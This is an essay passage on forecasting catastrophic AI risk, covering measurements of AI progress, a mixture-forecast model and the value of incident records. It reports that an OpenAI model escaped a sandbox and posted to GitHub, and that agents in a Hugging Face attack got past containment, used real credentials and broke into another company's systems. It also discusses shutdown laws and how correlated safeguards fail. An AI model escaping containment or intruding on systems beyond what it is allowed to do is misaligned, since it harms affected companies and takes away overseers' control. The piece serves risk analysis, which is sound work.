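Outsiders also check developers' safety arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that a risk report Anthropic had published in February did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey with a small sample. Such public criticism makes METR's more favourable findings easier to believe.

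Companies sometimes hold models back. Axios reports that OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

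*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Even if the bill passes, a shutdown order would help only if officials learned of the danger in time.

### Has AI progress sped up?

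Forecasters can test for a break in AI progress much more easily than for a break in the rate of catastrophes, because developers release new models every few weeks. Epoch AI first looked for one in the ECI scores of 17 record-setting models, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. The researchers compared a straight line with a line that bends once:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T),

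where t is time and T is the date of the bend. The score rises by b points a year before T and by b + c points a year afterwards.

In the best fit, the line bends on 8 April 2024, when the yearly gain rises from 8.3 points to 15.5. A standard measure that penalises extra parameters favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1, and a stricter one by 5.7 to 1. The date is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The researchers also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve, so progress might have sped up gradually.

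Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data and scored it mainly on its predictions for the next six months. On three of the measures, two separate lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so it is more certain that progress accelerated than that it did so suddenly.

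On the fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, a single straight line did best. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a break in the trend.

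Epoch AI's newest version of the analysis uses data from 1 September 2026. The researchers fitted one line to 10 record-setting models without reasoning and another to the 13 with it, and found that ECI scores rose by 6 points a year in the first group and 14 in the second. This describes the two groups but doesn't test for a break in the trend, because the researchers sorted the models in advance and counted every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model. The size of the difference also depends on the ECI's scale, since a point near the top may not represent the same gain in ability as a point near the bottom.

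METR measures AI progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, gives new estimates for 14 models, and fits an exponential trend. The second column below uses the earlier set of 170 tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
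|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth has been faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but part of the apparent acceleration comes from which tasks were chosen. The new set lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. For the period since 2019, METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

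METR's test tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. A further change in the trend would therefore be hard to detect with these tasks.

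### A possible second break

Progress may have sped up again since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings of METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

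METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

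The apparent acceleration in Epoch's public scores depends heavily on where the data stop. The record score rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then by 18.2 points a year until June 2026, which is 1.4 times as fast. But no model in the data released between then and mid-August set a new record. Extending the second period to mid-August lowers its rate to 14.4 points a year and removes most of the acceleration.

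Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the acceleration could feed on itself. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so doubling overall progress without extra computing power requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, then

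speed of finding methods = √(labour × computing power).

Labour would therefore have to rise four to nine times, which is the square of two to three. If AI already speeds researchers up that much, better models could speed them up further. This could plausibly cause another break, but it depends on the assumed formula. Cotra also notes that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, which would slow the process.

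### Faster progress and the rate of catastrophe

Even a proven break in capability would not establish that the rate of catastrophe had changed. As a simple model,

yearly rate = dangerous situations per year × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the harm becomes catastrophic.

Suppose more capable agents make dangerous situations ten times as common, while better monitoring and stronger defences each halve one of the other two factors. The rate then rises to 2.5 times its previous level. If monitoring instead cuts its factor to a tenth and defences don't improve, the rate stays the same, even though dangerous situations are ten times as common.

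A change in capability does not always mean a high risk of harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models from July 2026 was low, but thinks they may already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI's contribution to research. But harm can follow a change in capability by several years. Bird flu changed in 2016 in a way that helped it persist in wild birds, but it did not reach South America's sea lions until late 2022 or 2023.

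### An illustrative forecast

A mixture forecast can combine the historical record with these changes by averaging the old and new rates, weighting each by the probability that it now applies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the yearly risk that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity was 1 in 10,000 under the old process. A sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a new process now holds, with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. A worried forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a new process with a yearly risk of 1 in 100.

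The sceptic's yearly risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145. The worried forecaster's is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00505, about 35 times as high. The table also shows what happens if they disagree about only one of the two inputs.

| Chance of a new process | New rate of 1 in 1,000 | New rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000145 | 0.000595 |
| 50% | 0.00055 | 0.00505 |

Raising either input tenfold makes the sceptic's estimate about four times as high, but raising both tenfold makes it 35 times as high, because the two inputs are multiplied together.

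The old rate accounts for about two-thirds of the sceptic's estimate, but only 1% of the worried forecaster's. If a better count of past technologies showed that the old rate was 1 in 1,000, the sceptic's estimate would rise almost sevenfold, to 0.001, while the worried forecaster's would rise by only 9%. Settling which inventions belong in the reference class therefore can't reassure someone who already thinks the process has probably changed.

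Safety measures affect the forecast mainly by lowering the new rate. If testing, monitoring and shutdown powers cut that rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the worried forecaster's estimate falls by almost half. Allowing for a chance that AI has made the world safer than before would change the estimate much less, because removing the old risk entirely would lower the annual probability by at most 0.0001.

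Small yearly risks add up over time. If the current process, whichever it is, continues for the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the sceptic's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is about 1% and the worried forecaster's is about 27%. The median forecasts from the 2022 tournament, roughly 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts, fall between the two.

### Where sceptics and the worried disagree

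Measurements of AI progress mainly help show whether the process has changed. If such evidence convinced both forecasters that it had, their estimates would be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, still ten times apart. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, much of the disagreement similarly remained when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive.

Much of the argument is therefore about the new rate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders and cautious organisations to keep it low even if AI becomes very capable. Steinhardt expects systems that replicate, adapt and coordinate to be unusually dangerous. Evidence that monitors reliably catch misbehaving agents would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while repeated failures of several safeguards at once, especially ones developers thought they had fixed, would favour Steinhardt's.

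Waiting for catastrophes would reveal very little about whether the process has changed. After ten years without one, the worried forecaster's probability of a new process would fall only from 50% to 47.5%, and the sceptic's would stay close to 5%. Both need evidence from smaller, more frequent events.

### What AI incidents can show about the new rate

In one such event, the Hugging Face attack, agents got past their containment, used real login details and software vulnerabilities, and reached another company's systems. But Gridinsoft points out that OpenAI had weakened the model's refusals for the test and left out the safeguards its public products normally have. The attack is therefore strong evidence about what such agents can do, but weaker evidence about how often products in ordinary use will do it.

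Suppose both forecasters think an attack like this was three times as likely under a new process as under the old one. The sceptic's probability of a new process rises from 5% to about 14%, and the worried forecaster's from 50% to 75%. Each forecaster's estimate of the yearly risk rises by about half, so the gap between them barely narrows. An incident changes the forecast more if it also gives evidence about the new rate, such as how close it came to doing much greater damage.

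Counting incidents isn't enough to estimate that rate. If there are ten serious incidents a year, a catastrophe rate of 1 in 100 a year means that one incident in a thousand becomes a catastrophe. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take about 3,000 incidents without a catastrophe, or 300 years of data.

Investigators can learn faster by looking at each safeguard separately. Suppose an incident becomes a catastrophe only if three safeguards fail, and each fails one time in ten. About a hundred tests of each would be enough to estimate its failure rate roughly. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand incidents, but if one weakness defeats all of them, they fail together once in ten. This is why coordination among agents and reliance on the same few models matter. For the same reason, the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack should count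 as one observation, since they were working together.

A useful incident record would include cases where an AI system did something unauthorised and got past at least one safeguard, even if it did little damage. For each case, investigators would need to record which safeguards held, how long the problem went unnoticed and whether the repair worked. They would also need to know how many agents were running and for how long, because a rise in incidents could reflect wider use or better detection. Cases involving older systems that could only answer questions should get less weight.

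The reporting rules in the AI Kill Switch Act would produce a narrower record. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report events that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They would also have to report a few kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction or escaping human control, but only if it happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, so a similar attack might never enter the official record.
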